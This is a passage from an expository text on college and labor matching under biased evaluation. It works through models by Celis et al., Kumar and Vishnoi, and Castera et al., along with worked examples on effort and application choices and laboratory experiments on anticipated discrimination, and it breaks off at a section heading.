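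A procedure called *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, finds such a matching. Every candidate applies to her favorite college. Each college provisionally holds its highest scorers, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected candidates apply to their next choice, which compares them with the candidates it already holds and may drop some of those. The procedure ends when no college rejects anyone.

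If everybody prefers college A to college B, A takes the highest scorers and B takes the best of the rest. Bias at A therefore also affects B, because the candidates whom A wrongly rejects apply to B, while some who would otherwise have gone to B are at A.

### One score for all colleges

Some countries rank all candidates on a single list. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. One example is India's Joint Seat Allocation Authority, which places over 50,000 students a year in top engineering colleges. In the paper's model, a candidate's true merit is the same for every college, evaluators multiply the second group's merit by β, and candidates may rank the colleges in any order. There is then only one stable matching, which a central office produces by going down the list from the highest score and giving each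 candidate her favorite college that still has room.

Suppose the two groups are equally large, merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both, and the colleges together have places for a share C of all candidates. In a large market, the paper's result for the representation ratio comes to

(2C − (1 − β)) / (2Cβ + 1 − β).

With a β of 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 if the colleges have room for half of all candidates, 0.65 for a fifth, and 0.36 for a tenth. It reaches zero at a twentieth. The figure for a tenth is the same as in the contest with one institution, because the ratio depends on the total number of places, not on how many colleges share them.

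The same bias hardly lowers the quality of the students admitted. When there are places for half of all candidates, a β of 0.9 reduces the total true merit of those selected by less than 0.1 percent, and a β of 0.5 reduces it by about 4 percent. Colleges that monitor only the quality of their students would have little reason to suspect their evaluators of bias.

The division of places does affect who goes where. Suppose colleges A and B each take 10 percent of all candidates, everyone prefers A, and β is 0.9. A accepts 14.7 percent of the first group and 5.3 percent of the second. If a regulator requires the two colleges together to select 20 percent of each group, but lets the biased scores decide which college each selected candidate attends, the overall representation ratio becomes 1. A still accepts 14.7 and 5.3 percent, so all the extra members of the second group go to B.

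Celis and colleagues therefore propose reserving places for each group at every college in proportion to the group's size, and running a separate matching for each group. As with separate places in a single contest, bias then has no effect on who gets in, and nobody needs to know β. In simulations with scores from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, this rule kept the ratio of the groups' chances of getting their first choice at 0.9 or above, while a single quota across all the colleges left it at 0.5 or below. The proof assumes that both groups have the same distribution of merit and of preferences, and that all colleges value a candidate equally.

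### Two scores that may disagree

Colleges that read applications themselves will not always agree. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, give each candidate two independent qualities, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. College A scores the first quality only. College B scores a mixture,

γ × first quality + (1 − γ) × second quality,

so that γ measures how closely the two colleges' evaluations agree. At a γ of 1 they use the same score, and at 0 their scores are independent. Both colleges multiply the second group's scores by β, the groups are equally large, and everyone prefers A.

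The cutoff at A is

(2 − c) / (1 + 1/β),

where c measures the number of places at each college. The paper's text averages the two groups' selection rates and sets the average equal to c. But the cutoff formula, on which the later results rest, makes the two rates add up to c. The paper's example with c = 0.2 therefore describes two colleges that each take 10 percent of all candidates. With a β of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.853, and A accepts 14.7 and 5.3 percent of the two groups, as in the single contest.

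The table shows what happens at B in the two extreme cases.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by A | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| Accepted by B, if it uses the same score as A | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Accepted by B, if its score is independent | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| Accepted by either, same score | 24.2% | 15.8% |
| Accepted by either, independent scores | 28.4% | 11.6% |

The representation ratio falls from 0.652 with one score to 0.409 with independent scores. A second, independent opinion does not help the group that the first college undervalues here, because that opinion is equally biased and everyone else also gets another chance.

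When both colleges use the same score, only candidates below B's cutoff are rejected by both. If that cutoff is s, the share rejected by both is s in the first group and s/β in the second. When the scores are independent, a candidate is rejected by both only if she falls below both cutoffs. With cutoffs s and r, the shares are s × r in the first group and (s × r)/β² in the second, because bias affects both scores. Two independent scores with a β of 0.9 therefore produce the same overall selection rates as one shared score with a β of 0.81.

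The ratio stays at 0.409 until γ reaches about 0.12, then rises to 0.54 at γ = 0.5 and 0.652 at γ = 1. Kumar and Vishnoi prove that greater agreement between colleges never lowers the ratio if c is below one half and bias is mild enough for A to accept some members of the second group, which here means a β of at least 0.8. Under stronger bias, greater agreement can lower the ratio.

The difference is greatest at very selective colleges. If each takes 1 percent of all candidates and β is 0.98, the ratio is 0.34 with a shared score. With independent scores it is 0.005, so a 2 percent penalty, applied twice, excludes almost the entire second group.

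The paper suggests using such results to plan reforms. Colleges can reduce bias through blind reading or training, or increase agreement through common score sheets or shared models. The paper measures success by dividing the ratio by the highest ratio attainable at the same β. For a β of 0.85 and a γ of 0.4, the ratio is 0.329 and the highest attainable is 0.510, so the colleges achieve 64 percent. They could reach 80 percent by raising γ to 0.64 or β to 0.911. This measure makes agreement look more effective than it is, because colleges that agreed perfectly at this β would achieve 100 percent while still selecting the second group only about half as often as the first.

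The benefit of agreement also depends on how merit is distributed. Kumar and Vishnoi expect the trend to hold under weaker assumptions, such as mild correlation between qualities, but it reverses very slightly if both qualities follow the Pareto distribution that gave a ratio of 0.81 in the single contest with a 10 percent handicap. The ratio is then 0.81 with a shared score and about 0.82 with independent scores. Far above the average, a Pareto distribution thins out gradually, and bias removes the same proportion of the second group wherever the cutoff is. Bias at two high cutoffs therefore does about as much harm as bias at one lower cutoff. Colleges would need to know which kind of distribution they face before aligning their evaluations to improve representation.

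### When scores agree more for one group

Even without bias, a gap between groups can arise when colleges' scores agree more closely for one group than for another. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski study this in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (2022, revised 2025). They suggest that agreement may differ because, for example, one group submits standardized test scores less often where these are optional, or an algorithm that many colleges share is more informative about some applicants than about others. In Chile's school system in 2023, 21.3 percent of economically disadvantaged students had priority at a school because a sibling attended it, compared with 15.6 percent of other students. This priority usually applies at only one school, so it makes a student's rankings differ more from school to school.

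Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of scores at each of two colleges, and neither college is biased. Each college admits 10 percent of all candidates, and half of each group prefers each college. In the first group, a candidate's two scores are independent, while in the second group they are identical. Both colleges then have a cutoff of 0.86, which 14 percent of each group clears at either college. A member of the first group who is rejected by her preferred college still has a 14 percent chance at the other, while a member of the second group has none. As a result, 26 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second get a place, a representation ratio of 0.54.

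Castera and colleagues prove that, with two colleges, members of a group are more likely to be left without a place as the colleges' scores for them become more correlated, and less likely as the scores for other groups do. Higher correlation in any group also gives more students in every group their first choice. In the example, 10.6 percent of candidates get their first choice if everyone's scores are independent, 14 percent if one group's scores agree, and 20 percent if everyone's do. The result is consistent with Kumar and Vishnoi's, because they vary the agreement between scores for both groups at once. A reform that made colleges agree more closely about the disadvantaged group alone could leave more of its members without a place.

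The effect of evaluation errors also depends on the number of colleges. In Peng and Garg's model, many colleges want the same students, and each sees a student's true value plus its own independent error. A student needs only one college to rate her highly, so the largest error in her favor matters most. As the number of colleges grows, the result depends on how common very large errors are. If they are rare enough, for example because errors cannot exceed some limit, the errors stop affecting who gets in, and only the best students get places. If errors are long-tailed, so that a few are enormous, every student's chance of a place becomes the same, whatever her value.

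A penalty that all colleges subtract from one group's scores has the same effect as lowering the true value of the group's members. The two results therefore imply that the penalty would shut out every member of the group near the cutoff in the first case and do no harm in the second. But the second case does not reward merit either, so a student who expects that case has no reason to work.

### Choosing which college to work for

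Neither of the two studies of biased matching lets candidates choose their effort. Kumar and Vishnoi leave open what happens when candidates adjust their effort or signals in response to perceived bias. A small example, not from their paper, shows that the results can differ sharply from those with fixed merit.

Colleges A and B each admit 10 percent of all candidates, who come from two groups of equal size. A place at A is worth 1 and a place at B is worth 0.5. Both colleges use the same score, which equals a candidate's effort, and a biased college multiplies the second group's scores by 0.9. Ability, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and an effort of e lowers a candidate's payoff by e/θ.

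Let the cutoffs be a and b. Nobody gains by exceeding a cutoff, so a member of the first group has three options:

- work for A and get 1 − a/θ
- work for B and get 0.5 − b/θ
- do nothing and get 0.

She prefers B to nothing if θ is at least 2b, and A to B if θ is at least 2(a − b). Without bias, the most able tenth of each group goes to A and the next tenth to B, so 2(a − b) = 0.9 and 2b = 0.8. The cutoffs are a = 0.85 and b = 0.4.

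Now suppose both colleges are biased. A member of the second group needs an effort of a/0.9 for A or b/0.9 for B. Both of her ability thresholds rise by the same factor, to 2(a − b)/0.9 and 2b/0.9. Write x for 2(a − b) and z for 2b. Filling the places requires

(1 − x) + (1 − x/0.9) = 0.2 for A, and (1 − z) + (1 − z/0.9) = 0.4 for both colleges together.

The solutions are x = 0.853 and z = 0.758, the same cutoffs as in the model with fixed merit and a shared score, so the selection rates are also the same. A accepts 14.7 percent of the first group and 5.3 percent of the second, and 24.2 and 15.8 percent respectively get a place somewhere. The results match because a second-group candidate of ability θ faces the same choices as a first-group candidate of ability 0.9θ. The match would hold for any distribution of ability and any number of colleges, as long as all the colleges share the score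 and the bias.

However, second-group candidates who get in have worked 11 percent harder than first-group candidates at the same college. The cutoffs are 0.805 at A and 0.379 at B, and members of the second group must make efforts of 0.895 and 0.421 to reach them.

If only A is biased, the two models give different results. Bias no longer affects the choice between B and nothing, so the 20 percent of each group with an ability of at least 0.8 all get a place somewhere, and b is 0.4. Bias still affects the choice between A and B. A first-group candidate works for A if her ability is at least 2(a − 0.4), and a second-group candidate if hers is at least 2(a/0.9 − 0.4). A fills its places if these thresholds add up to 1.8, which again gives a cutoff of 0.805. The thresholds are then 0.811 and 0.989, so A accepts 18.9 percent of the first group and only 1.1 percent of the second.

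With fixed merit, the same bias at A leaves the second group with 5.3 percent. The difference arises because a candidate who can get into B decides whether A is worth the extra effort. Lena can get into B with an effort of 0.4. Getting into A takes another 0.405 if she belongs to the first group and another 0.495, or 22 percent more, if she belongs to the second. The bias raises the total effort needed for A by only 11 percent, but the whole increase falls on the extra effort beyond B. When both colleges are biased, that extra effort rises by only 11 percent.

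A's bias therefore harms A more when a place at B is worth more. If a place at B were worth 0.25, 3.9 percent of the second group would go to A. If it were worth five ninths or more, none would, and A would fill its places with the ablest fifth of the first group while the ablest fifth of the second went to B. If merit were fixed, the value of a place at B would make no difference as long as everyone preferred A.

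If only B, the lower college and the safe option, is biased, members of the second group need more effort to get into it, and some of them work to get into A instead. The equations then give cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.379, and A accepts 5.8 percent of the first group and 14.2 percent of the second.

| Biased college | Accepted by A, merit fixed | Accepted by A, effort chosen | Accepted by either, both models |
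|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
| Both | 14.7% and 5.3% | 14.7% and 5.3% | 24.2% and 15.8% |
| Only A | 14.7% and 5.3% | 18.9% and 1.1% | 20% and 20% |
| Only B | 10% and 10% | 5.8% and 14.2% | 24.2% and 15.8% |

(Each pair gives the first group's rate and then the second's.)

In the last row, college A is perfectly fair but accepts the second group more than twice as often as the first. An observer who saw only A's records might accuse it of favoritism. In the row above, the overall representation ratio is 1, so a regulator who checked only the total would find nothing wrong.

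Kumar and Vishnoi note that, when merit is fixed, a less biased college can "rescue" candidates who narrowly miss a place at a more biased one. In the example, B rescues these candidates, and every able member of the second group gets a place. But once candidates know that B is fair, most of those who would have got into A stop trying.

As in the contest with one institution, a false belief has the same effect on selection rates as real bias. If A is fair but the second group believes it is biased against them, A's selection rates are still 18.9 percent for the first group and 1.1 percent for the second. A rumor of bias at one college can therefore deter almost all its applicants from a group, even if that group is as able as the other and prefers that college.

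Candidates' effort also makes one method of measuring bias unreliable. Kumar and Vishnoi suggest estimating β from the top college's cutoff by solving the cutoff formula for β. In the example with no bias, where A's cutoff is 0.85, this gives a β of 0.89. If both colleges have a β of 0.9, it gives 0.81. The formula is based on the cutoff being a fixed quality, but here the cutoff is the effort that competition for places produces.

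In the example, reserving places for each group at each college, as Celis and colleagues propose, still leads members of the second group to make the same efforts, 0.85 and 0.4, as they would without bias.

The size of these effects depends on the assumptions. If ability follows the Pareto distribution used above instead of being evenly spread, bias at A alone gives the second group a selection rate there of 8.2 percent against 11.8 percent for the first, a ratio of 0.70. With fixed merit the ratio would be 0.81, so the choice of effort still widens the gap, but far less than when ability is evenly spread. The example also assumes that scores contain no luck. If they did, preparing for A would raise a candidate's chances at B too, which would probably make the choice between them less stark.

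### Matching rules and the reward for improvement

A college system's choice of matching rule can affect whether candidates report their preferences truthfully. Under deferred acceptance, when candidates do the applying, none of them can gain by misstating her preferences, whatever the others do. Sönmez, in *School Matching*, contrasts this with the rule that Boston's public schools used from 1988 to 2005, under which each school first admitted students who had listed it first and considered others only if places remained. Suppose a place at school A is worth 1 to Lena, a place at school B is worth 0.4, and she is sure of B only if she lists it first. If she thinks she has a 50 percent chance at A, she lists A first. If she expects bias to cut that chance to 30 percent, she lists B first, even though she prefers A.

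Under deferred acceptance, a candidate can list A first at no risk. However, she submits her list after she has prepared, so the rule does not protect the effort she has already spent. In the example with bias at A alone, 98.9 percent of the second group would not get into A even if all of them truthfully ranked it first.

Under some matching rules, a better score can lead to a worse placement. Balinski and Sönmez (1999), in *A tale of two mechanisms*, analyzed the rule that Turkey used to place students in universities by exam. Sönmez illustrates the flaw with two colleges and two students, here called Ayla and Baran. Ayla wants the engineering college, which ranks applicants by mathematics, and Baran wants the law college, which ranks them by verbal skills. Ayla scores 6 in mathematics and 8 in verbal skills, while Baran scores 8 in mathematics and 6 in verbal skills. The Turkish rule first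 offers each place to the top scorer in the relevant test, so Baran gets engineering and Ayla gets law. Neither has two offers, so the procedure stops and both end up with their second choice.

If Ayla had scored 5 on both tests, Baran would have come first in both and received both offers. He would have kept law and released engineering, and Ayla would have gotten her favorite place by doing worse. Under this rule, bias can help its victim in the same way. If evaluators multiplied Ayla's original scores by 0.7, she would have 4.2 and 5.6, Baran would again come first in both tests, and she would get engineering.

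A rule *respects improvements* if a higher score never gives a student a worse place. The version of deferred acceptance in which students apply respects improvements. According to Sönmez's lectures, it is the only rule that does so and also meets three basic conditions: no student loses a place she wants to someone with a lower score in the relevant test, no wanted place stays empty, and nobody gets a place she likes less than having none. Here this version would give both Ayla and Baran their first choices.

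The guarantee is only that extra effort cannot hurt Lena. It may not help her enough to be worthwhile. The guarantee also applies to scores, so it holds even if a biased evaluator counts only nine tenths of each improvement. The matching in the effort example above satisfies the guarantee throughout.

Hatfield, Kojima and Narita (2011) show that under any stable matching rule, a school can sometimes get a worse intake when students come to like it more. A college that became more popular by proving itself fair could therefore sometimes end up with students it values less.

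### Investing before the match

Unlike the colleges in these models, most employers can vary what they offer. Economists have long worried about investments that people make before they know whom they will work with. A worker who acquires a skill bears the whole cost but has to share the gain with an employer who bargains over pay. This *hold-up problem* suggests that workers will invest too little.

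Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (2001), in *Efficient Non-Contractible Investments in Large Economies*, asked whether competition for partners leads people to invest efficiently. In their model, many buyers and sellers, who could equally be workers and firms, choose their investments, then pair up and bargain over what they produce. An efficient equilibrium always exists. If an employer tries to take too much of the gain from a worker's skill, the worker can go to another employer who would value that skill almost as much.

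Other equilibria can exist. In one of the paper's examples, a worker with skill b and a firm with equipment s produce b × s if that product is at most one half, and 2(b × s)² if it is larger, so high investments on both sides reinforce each other. The paper's cost formula, b⁵/(5i), contains an index i that runs from 0.2 to 0.3 and is higher for those who find investing easier. In an underinvestment equilibrium, the worker and firm with the highest index each choose about 0.67 and together gain 0.27 after costs. If both chose 1.2, they would together gain 0.83. But if only the worker invested more, she would get at most 0.131, slightly less than the 0.134 she gets now.

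As in Coate and Loury's trap, no individual can escape alone, but here no employer misjudges anybody and no group is involved. The trap disappears if people differ enough. If the index ran from 0.2 to beyond 0.63, for example, some people at the top would find high investment worthwhile anyway, and the low equilibrium would no longer hold. Cole and colleagues also find an equilibrium in which some pairs invest too much.

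Flexible pay makes the efficient outcome possible. Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2014), in *Investment Incentives in Labor Market Matching*, found that when firms can choose among enough different salaries, the stable matching that workers like best gives them nearly efficient incentives to acquire skills. Hopkins (2010) found that when workers signal their ability to firms of different quality and wages are rigid, less able workers can invest inefficiently little in education.

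None of these three papers studies biased evaluation, but their logic suggests that the effect of bias depends on whether pay is negotiable. If one employer undervalues a candidate by a tenth, another can profit by offering her more, which restores the return to her skill. Colleges usually cannot compete on price in this way. A fair college can admit the best of an undervalued group, as B does in the effort example, but it cannot make its own place worth as much as one at A. Negotiable pay would help less if all employers shared the same bias, because no fair employer would be left to offer more.

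### Where to apply

The models above let everyone apply everywhere, but real applications take money and time, so candidates have to choose where to apply. *Student Portfolios and the College Admissions Problem* (Chade, Lewis and Smith, 2014) models two colleges, one better than the other, that evaluate costly applications with some error. The colleges' admission standards adjust until the places are full, and each college's standard affects who applies to the other.

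Expected bias can lead a candidate to apply to fewer colleges, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose college A is worth 1 to her, college B is worth 0.5, each application costs 0.1, and the colleges decide independently. If she has a 20 percent chance at A and a 60 percent chance at B, she should apply to both. Adding A to her application to B raises her expected payoff by 0.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.14, which is more than the application costs. If she expects bias to reduce her chances to 12 percent at A and 50 percent at B, adding A raises it by only 0.09, so she applies only to B.

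A stronger candidate responds to expected bias by applying more widely. If her chances are 85 percent at A and 95 percent at B, she applies only to A, because applying to B as well would add just 0.15 × 0.475 = 0.07. If she expects bias to lower her chances to 70 and 90 percent, applying to B would add 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135, so she applies to both. Expected bias therefore leads one candidate to send fewer applications and the other to send more, while moving both toward the less selective college.

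The pattern does not hold for the weakest candidates. A candidate with an 11 percent chance at A and a 15 percent chance at B gains 0.01 by applying to A alone and loses 0.025 by applying to B alone, so she applies to A, the better college. Chade and colleagues show that weaker students can apply more aggressively than stronger ones in equilibrium, and that the weaker college may set the higher standard. They also find that affirmative action leads minority applicants to choose their applications as if they were majority students of higher caliber. By the same reasoning, applicants who expect a penalty should apply as if they were weaker than they are. For most of them, though not the weakest, this means aiming lower.

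How widely applicants should spread their applications depends on whether colleges agree. Ali and Shorrer (2021) study an applicant for whom a rejection from a less selective college suggests that a more selective one would reject her too. Her best choice is a mixture of ambitious, realistic and safe colleges, and when applications become cheaper she adds both more selective and less selective ones. If all the colleges use the same biased score, a second application to a similar college adds little, and only a less selective one gives much protection. If the colleges judge independently, each additional application is a new chance, even if every college is biased. Applicants who misjudge how closely colleges agree can therefore choose badly even if they are right about the bias.

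## Experiments on effort under expected discrimination

People who expect discrimination often differ from those who don't in schooling, ability and past experience, so comparing how hard the two groups work does not isolate the effect of the expectation. Experimenters can instead create the expectation, or change it for a random half of the participants, and then observe what people do.

### Making a stereotype in the laboratory

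Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, turned the idea of a self-confirming belief into a classroom game. The teacher randomly makes each student an employer, a green worker or a purple worker, and the workers decide whether to invest in skills. The game can end without any stereotype. Veconlab, at the University of Virginia, offers a web version of the Coate–Loury hiring game called *Statistical Discrimination* and tells teachers that outcomes with no color effect are also common in class. Duell and Landa (2019), in *Strategic Discrimination in Hierarchies*, add that the classroom result relies on early, visible differences between the groups, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later gap comes from expectations alone.

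Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, deliberately created such a difference, removed it, and measured what remained. They ran 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine, with 268 participants, each of whom played a firm, a green worker or a purple worker for a whole session. In every round, each worker was randomly paired with a firm. The worker decided whether to invest while the firm, knowing only the worker's color, decided whether to hire. A hired worker earned $16 after investing and $14 otherwise. A worker who wasn't hired earned $8 after investing and $12 otherwise. The firm earned $16 from hiring a worker who had invested, $4 from hiring one who hadn't, and $12 from hiring nobody. A worker therefore did best to invest only if they thought the chance of being hired was at least two thirds, and a firm did best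 to hire only if it thought the chance that the worker had invested was at least two thirds. Participants were paid for one randomly chosen round.

For the first ten rounds, investing cost purple workers $4 more than green workers, so investing was never profitable for them. For the next ten, the costs were equal. Then firms received a subsidy for hiring purple workers, which was $2 for ten rounds in some sessions, $9 for ten rounds in others, and $2 for twenty rounds in the rest. The last ten rounds had no subsidy. The table shows how often purple workers invested, with the figure for green workers in brackets.

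| Stage | $2 for 10 rounds | $9 for 10 rounds | $2 for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost for purple workers | 7% (90%) | 14% (92%) | 5% (88%) |
| Equal costs | 50% (86%) | 58% (89%) | 75% (83%) |
| Subsidy for hiring purple workers | 65% (76%) | 69% (78%) | 88% (74%) |
| Subsidy removed | 48% (80%) | 59% (83%) | 67% (80%) |

The second row shows discouragement. Purple workers now faced the same costs as green workers, yet in the first two sets of sessions they invested over 30 percentage points less often, and firms hired them just over half the time, compared with about 90 percent for green workers. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The discouragement was only partial, since just 8 of the 67 purple workers never invested in this stage, whereas nobody invests in the theory's bad equilibrium.

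While the subsidies were in place, firms hired purple workers between 70 and 86 percent of the time, and the gap in investment shrank or reversed. When the two shorter subsidies ended, investment by purple workers fell back to its earlier level, and firms hired them less often than before the subsidy (42 and 52 percent, compared with 52 and 54 percent). The $9 subsidy made hiring a purple worker the better choice for firms whatever the worker did. It mirrored the handicap that had started the problem, but it did not undo the problem.

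Dianat and colleagues see a somewhat more lasting effect from the twenty-round subsidy, because the gaps that remained afterwards were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The evidence for that is thin. The stereotype had barely taken hold in those sessions, where purple workers already invested 75 percent of the time before the subsidy. Afterwards they invested 67 percent of the time, so the gap in investment grew from 8 points to 13. Firms hired purple workers at the same rate before and after, 63 percent, and the hiring gap narrowed only because they hired fewer green workers. (Leaving out the three sessions with the smallest initial gaps did not change the paper's overall results.)

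Participants were also paid to state how likely they thought the other side was to cooperate. About 85 percent of decisions were the best response to the beliefs people had just stated, so beliefs explain most of the behavior. Firms' beliefs about purple workers hardly rose during the subsidy. Given the beliefs they reported during it, firms would have hired purple workers without the subsidy in only 42 and 47 percent of encounters in the two shorter treatments, and in 67 percent in the longer one. Firms and purple workers were too pessimistic when the subsidy arrived and too optimistic when it ended. In the $9 sessions, for example, firms hired 86 percent of the purple workers they met, more than enough to make investing worthwhile, but purple workers still declined to invest almost a third of the time.

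This stickiness may come partly from the record that participants saw. The screen showed each color's average investment over all earlier rounds, including the ten in which purple workers had no reason to invest. By the end of the short $2 subsidy, it would have shown an average of about 41 percent for purple workers, although they invested 65 percent of the time during the subsidy. But the experiment also made it easy to unlearn a stereotype, because firms found out after every round whether the worker they had turned down had invested. Real employers seldom learn this. Another paper titled *Experience-Based Discrimination*, in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, models how employers with bad early experiences of a group hire fewer of its members, so they stop learning about the group and their bad impression persists.

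Other laboratory tests of affirmative action seem to contradict this one. Dianat and colleagues report that Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) found workers invested significantly more after a policy favoring them had ended than while it was in force. In that experiment, as in the Coate–Loury model, workers who are sure of the job have little reason to invest. In the Irvine game, investing is worth $2 more to a worker who gets the job, so the incentive is strongest when the job is certain. Both results follow from these incentives, so whether a hiring preference discourages its beneficiaries from investing in a skill depends on whether the skill still raises their pay once they are hired.

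### Correcting a belief that was too pessimistic

The workers in the Irvine game learned from the early rounds to expect few offers. Korlyakova (2022), in *Do Pessimistic Expectations About Discrimination Make Minorities Withdraw Their Effort?*, instead studied beliefs people held before the experiment. The online experiment included 2,000 African Americans, broadly representative of the African American population in age, gender and region.

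In an earlier survey, 100 white respondents had each divided $2 between a white person and an African American person. Korlyakova asked participants how many of the 100 had given the African American person at least as much as the white person. The average guess was 36, but the actual number was 87. About 96 percent of participants overestimated the discrimination, and people in every demographic group made this error. Korlyakova then told a random half of the participants the true figure.

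Participants then had five minutes to work on 20 multiple-choice math problems. Each was paired with a white person who did the same task, and a third person, also white, would divide $2 between them. Participants knew that the third person might see the race and results of both people in the pair.

Participants who had not received the information expected, on average, that 47 percent of third parties would treat an equally productive African American person at least as well as a white person. The information raised this estimate by 18 points (95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 20). The true figure was 90 percent, so even the informed group remained much too pessimistic.

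The informed group tried very slightly less hard than the others, whereas it should have tried harder if pessimism discourages people. Informed participants attempted 0.31 fewer problems than the 17.75 that the others attempted, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.58 fewer. They solved 0.24 fewer, against an average of 12.15, but this difference could be chance because the interval runs from 0.61 fewer to 0.13 more. Even the upper end of that interval is a gain of only about 1 percent. At least on this task, correcting people's beliefs by 18 points did not increase effort by any sizable amount.

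The evidence that effort fell is weaker. Only 57 percent of participants answered all three questions about the rules correctly. Among them, the drop in problems attempted was nearly as large, at 0.26, but no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was smaller. The drop came from men, who attempted 0.43 fewer problems and solved 0.63 fewer, while women showed no clear change. Korlyakova had planned the comparison by gender in advance, but had also planned comparisons by education and politics. With several outcomes in each, one or two striking differences are to be expected by chance. The suggested explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that men respond more to competition and that news of fairer treatment made the task feel less like a contest against a favored rival.

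Within the uninformed group, people who expected less discrimination solved slightly more problems, though the relationship was not statistically significant. When the experiment changed beliefs at random, expecting less discrimination if anything reduced the number of problems solved, so the correlation alone is not good evidence that optimism raises performance.

The results fit compensating effort, but the message may also have changed how much participants expected one more correct answer to raise their payment. Effort depends on this expected gain, and the experiment did not measure it. It measured only how often participants expected fair treatment. In the earlier survey, the white respondents divided money that nobody had worked for, and most gave the African American person at least an equal share. A participant might conclude that the third party would split the $2 evenly whatever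 the scores, so extra answers would earn nothing. A pessimist might think that a biased third party would agree to an even split only after seeing a clearly better score, and so work harder, even though the rules set no such cutoff.

The information did not change how willing participants were to pay to hide race, or how much they overstated their own scores. In each of six decisions, participants could give up a small sum, from nothing to $1, to hide both people's race from the third party. They chose to hide it in about half of these decisions, and only 17 percent of uninformed participants never did.

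### Women who expected a penalty that did not come

In *Anticipated Discrimination, Choices, and Performance* (Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues, 2020), candidates could respond only by changing what employers saw. The 434 participants at the University of Exeter formed groups of two firms and five workers, and each firm hired one worker. A hired worker and the firm each earned £1.50 for every correct answer the worker gave in a later task, while an unhired worker earned £0.50 per answer. Firms saw only a male, female or neutral avatar for each worker, and didn't know that the workers had chosen their avatars.

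When workers did not know what the task would be, 64 percent of women chose a female avatar. When they knew it was adding numbers, which people tend to associate with men, only 36 percent did (p = 0.004 for the drop), while 40 percent chose a male avatar and 24 percent a neutral one. Men mostly chose male avatars throughout, even before a task of reading emotions from faces, for which a survey of similar students had found a stereotype favoring women. Women's choices did not depend on how good they turned out to be at adding. The researchers did not ask workers what they expected, so the expectation of bias is an inference from their choice of avatar.

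The firms did not favor male avatars, though the women seem to have feared they would. Charness and colleagues report that, in the adding task that workers knew about, 37.5 percent of the workers hired had male avatars and 35 percent had female ones. These shares understate how well female avatars did, because far fewer workers used them. The table shows the chance of being hired with each type of avatar, calculated from the paper's percentages.

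| Avatar, adding task known in advance | Workers using it | Hired | Chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| Female | 23 | 14 | 61% |
| Neutral | 23 | 11 | 48% |

At these rates, a woman who solved six sums, the average for women, could expect to earn about £6.70 with a female avatar and £4.70 with a male one. The numbers are small, the mix of avatars differed between groups, and the rates would have changed if more women had chosen female avatars. Charness and colleagues call their hiring results initial evidence. Still, the women who hid their gender seem to have earned less as a result. The firms had a reason to prefer men, since men solved 9.1 sums on average and women 6.0.

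Despite the paper's title, that gap in performance is weak evidence of how workers respond to expected discrimination. The researchers report performance by gender and task, but not by whether workers knew the task when they chose an avatar. Workers also did the sums after the firms had hired, so their effort could not affect the hiring decision. The gap might reflect practice, confidence or the stereotype itself, and the design cannot separate these explanations. Men and women scored the same on the emotions task, 12 out of 15.

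### Bonuses from one's own group and from the other

Duell and Landa let the evaluator respond to results. They divided 110 participants in a New York University laboratory into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and had each group work together on a short quiz. Half of the participants then acted as workers and half as supervisors for 20 rounds, with new partners each time. The computer gave each worker an ability of 1, 2 or 3. The worker chose an effort of 1, 2 or 3, at a cost, and the result was the sum of ability, effort and a random −1, 0 or 1. The supervisor saw the result and the worker's painter group, but not the worker's ability or effort. The supervisor then decided whether to award a bonus, which cost the supervisor nothing, and bet on whether effort or ability had contributed more.

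Even groups this artificial created a bias. Three quarters of the supervisors made the bonus depend on the result, and on average they required 3.9 points from a worker in their own group and 4.6 from a worker in the other, a difference of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.14 to 1.07). They attributed a good result to effort rather than talent 56 percent of the time for their own group and 43 percent for the other.

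Workers did not anticipate most of this bias. They expected the other group's supervisors to demand only 0.10 points more than their own group's supervisors, a difference that could be due to chance. Korlyakova's participants made the opposite error and expected far more bias than there was.

On average, workers tried equally hard for supervisors from their own group and from the other group. The difference was 0.05 on the three-point scale (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15). Duell and Landa found two opposite tendencies within this average. Workers who expected a supervisor to demand a higher result tried harder, by about 0.2 for each extra point, whichever group the supervisor came from. With this tendency held fixed, workers made less effort for the other group's supervisors, by 0.14 (interval 0.02 to 0.26), if they thought those supervisors demanded more of them than their own group's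 did. The first tendency resembles compensating effort and the second discouragement, and they roughly cancelled out.

Very high expected demands may discourage workers, as they discourage candidates far below a cutoff. Workers who expected to need at least 5 points, and to need more from the other group's supervisors than from their own, put in 0.39 less effort for the other group. The interval runs from 0.96 less to 0.35 more, so the true difference could be in either direction.

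These patterns are also weaker evidence than Korlyakova's in one respect, because the experiment did not randomly vary workers' beliefs. Workers revealed their expectations by looking up payoffs on the screen where they chose their effort, and Duell and Landa acknowledge that this makes the two measures more closely related than they would otherwise be. People who were inclined to work hard may also have looked up higher targets.

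The supervisors' bets were wrong on average, because workers from the other group had tried just as hard. This mistake would keep a real penalty going, since a supervisor who underrates effort sees no reason to lower the standard. To test whether the mistake came from the incentives or from prejudice, Duell and Landa ran a version without bonuses on about 40 more participants and found no group difference in how supervisors explained results. They conclude that the bias depends on supervisors and workers having to anticipate each other. But only about 20 people acted as supervisors in that version, and the confidence interval for good results, from −0.20 to 0.15, includes the 0.14 found in the main experiment, so the version without bonuses cannot rule out the same bias.

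### Why the answers differ

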